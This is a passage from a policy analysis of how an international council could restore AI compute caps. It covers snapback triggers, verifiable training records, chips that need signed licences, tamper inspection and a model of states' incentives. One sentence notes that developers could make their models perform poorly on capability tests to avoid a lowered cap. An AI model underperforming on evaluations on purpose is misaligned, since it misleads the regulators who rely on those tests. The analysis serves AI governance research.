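A dispute over whether a snapback notice is valid would damage a compute cap more than it damages sanctions. Russia and China rejected the 2025 snapback of sanctions on Iran, but the EU could still freeze Iranian assets. A compute cap works badly if only some members accept that it has returned, because those who comply fall behind those who do not. If the United States accepted a notice and China called it invalid, Washington would probably not hold its own developers to the old cap for long.

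The other difference from sanctions is that restoring a cap does not remove the models developers trained under the higher cap.

| What the council wants to limit again | Whether it can |
|---|---|
| New training runs | Yes, if inspectors still have access to large data centres |
| Runs in progress | Yes, but the checkpoints remain |
| Further training of existing models | Only if the cap counts all the computation a model has received |
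| The use of chips | Yes, if states kept registering and monitoring them |
| Models that run only in known data centres | Yes, because the operators can switch them off |
| Models that someone has published or stolen | No |
| What developers learned from larger models | No |

Further training of an existing model is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP before the old cap returns, then trains it with another 9 × 10²³ FLOP afterwards and calls this a new run below the cap. Ten such runs would nearly double the computation used to train the model.

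*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the related trick of splitting one large run into many small ones. It suggests that each run should start from random values an inspector can reproduce, which would show that the developer had not begun with an existing model. The council might still want to allow some further training of older models to fix faults.

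Whether the council can withdraw a model depends on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. When the council raises the cap, it could require developers to keep the weights of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP in registered data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to develop good enough security for this. Inspectors would also have to stay while the higher cap was in force. Otherwise, members who opposed the old cap could block the inspectors' return, as Russia and China did with the UN experts on Iran.

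### Who should be able to start the return

The choice of trigger is a trade-off between false alarms and failures to act. Suppose each of the fifteen members has a 5 percent chance each year of wanting to send a notice without good reason. When a real danger appears, each has a 30 percent chance of recognising it and being willing to act. If members decide independently, the results are as follows.

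| Who starts the return | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of action on a real danger | Likely form of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 54% | Over 99% | A state whose companies are behind freezes its rivals' runs |
| Three states | 4% | 87% | Three allies do the same |
| Eight states | Almost zero | 5% | States without AI companies restrict those that have them |
| An expert body | Depends on its test | Depends on its independence | Governments compete over appointments |

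The percentages are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If governments were more reluctant, and each had a 10 percent chance of acting on a real danger, at least three would act only 18 percent of the time, and at least one would act 79 percent of the time. Governments also influence one another, so the treaty might require that the three come from different alliances.

One state could misuse its trigger for commercial reasons by sending a notice in the last week of a rival's training run. It could also threaten to send a notice during negotiations. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, treat this kind of leverage as a possible advantage. In one of their proposals, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect that states would rarely do so, but that those lagging behind could bargain for slower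 development or a share of the technology. A leading state would probably see this bargaining as blackmail.

The government most likely to learn that a model has behaved dangerously is the one whose company built it. That government is also likely to be the most reluctant to report the incident, because a freeze would hurt the company. Even if it did report the incident, others might not believe it. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a report could look like an attempt to trick competitors into excessive caution. If data centres kept verifiable records of training and testing, the government could prove what had happened.

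A majority vote is the best protection against abuse by one state, and it satisfies the condition that the two thresholds add up to more than fifteen. But members would need time to examine the evidence and find eight votes, while a run on 100,000 chips could finish in three days. If a majority vote triggers the snapback, someone else therefore has to order the interim freeze.

An expert body could do that, but it would need a workable test. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. They propose that a panel regularly revise the compute threshold, using broad tests of ability. For example, if a new model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP performed as well as an earlier one trained with 10²⁵, the panel could lower the cap to a quarter of its previous level. Developers would then have a reason to make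 their models perform poorly on the tests.

The panel could not settle such doubts by looking inside the models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes current techniques for understanding models' inner workings as inadequate for reliable verification by other parties. Counting accidents would be simpler, but the severity threshold would have to be high. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, more than one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

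A freeze that either three states or an expert panel could start seems safer than one that any state could start alone. The panel could act when governments were reluctant to accuse one another. A single state might still be allowed to start a freeze if it could produce a verifiable record of a forbidden training run.

### Chips that need continuing permission

Even after a valid notice, someone has to stop data centres in countries that wanted to keep the higher cap. Several researchers propose building a way to do this into the chips.

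*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence as a small file that identifies a chip and specifies how much work it may do. One or more regulators sign the file with secret cryptographic keys. The chip checks the signatures, counts its work and halts when its allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes an option for the chip to continue at reduced capacity instead of halting.

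If every licence needs signatures from several states, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and the others cannot override the refusal. Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so the chips would stop only if all those states refused. In the example, a run above 10²⁴ FLOP could require ten of the council's fifteen signatures, the same number as the override vote.

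The length of a licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If the states had just signed thirty-day licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could still complete ten runs. To limit that cluster to another 10²⁴ FLOP, the licences could last no more than about seven hours. With the same limit, licences for a cluster of 10,000 chips could last almost three days.

Aarne and Petrie would put the rules on the hardware, where a protected processor attached to each AI chip would apply them. Every state or bloc in a small group of "approvers" would have to sign any change. Each version of the rules would expire after, for example, three months. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the existing one. Without an extension, the chips would lock.

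This design would not produce a snapback without changes. Once the approvers had raised the cap, a majority could keep extending the higher one, while a return to the old cap would need everyone's signature. To reverse this, the higher cap would have to be temporary, with the old cap returning unless ten states renewed the higher one. Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter set of fallback rules that could do this, but they expect these to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. They also consider a "ratchet" that allows rules only to become more permissive, which would rule out a snapback.

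#### What remains unproven

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips able to run only approved work would take two to five years to develop. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the protected processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), it could be possible to verify work in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These are forecasts, and the technology would have to withstand tampering by governments that keep the chips in their own buildings.

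*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of independent security checks in each chip to make physical attacks harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one. If someone had altered the 10,000 needed for a month-long training run, inspectors would almost certainly examine at least one. But these inspections would not catch tampering after the chips reached a data centre, and one software flaw might unlock huge numbers of chips at once. States would also have to find and monitor the many older chips without such a lock.

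A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links between groups. Such groups can run models for users efficiently but are poorly suited to training large models together. One group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. Inspectors with cameras could check the connections without seeing any code, and the researchers expected this to take one or two years to develop. Advances in training over slow links could make the limit ineffective.

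#### Why states might refuse

A government that accepted foreign signatures would let other countries switch off chips on its territory, including chips that ran its hospitals or banks. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research, while other chips would follow fixed rules. This would reduce the risk only if engineers could reliably separate the two uses.

Governments may also suspect that the design hides a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rival blocs could each build their own security processor and require the two to agree, though this would cost more.

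The most serious objection is that a state could secretly find a way to free its own chips, then refuse to sign licences for everyone else and keep training alone. If the agreement only monitored chips and could not disable them, the other states could respond as soon as they detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a monitoring-only agreement would probably be more stable, even though it would be easier to break.

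They also use a simple model of when a state would stay in an agreement. The agreement is worth 1 to the state, and winning an AI race is worth W. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the state's chance of winning after breaking the agreement first, the state stays when W × (1 − d) × p is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, it stays as long as p is below about 74 percent. For a leading state that expected to win 80 percent of the time, racing would be worth 1.08, so it would leave. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 percent, racing would be worth 0.96, and it would stay.

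In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. Still, it suggests that a leading state's willingness to accept such chips depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. The technical study *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements but leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.
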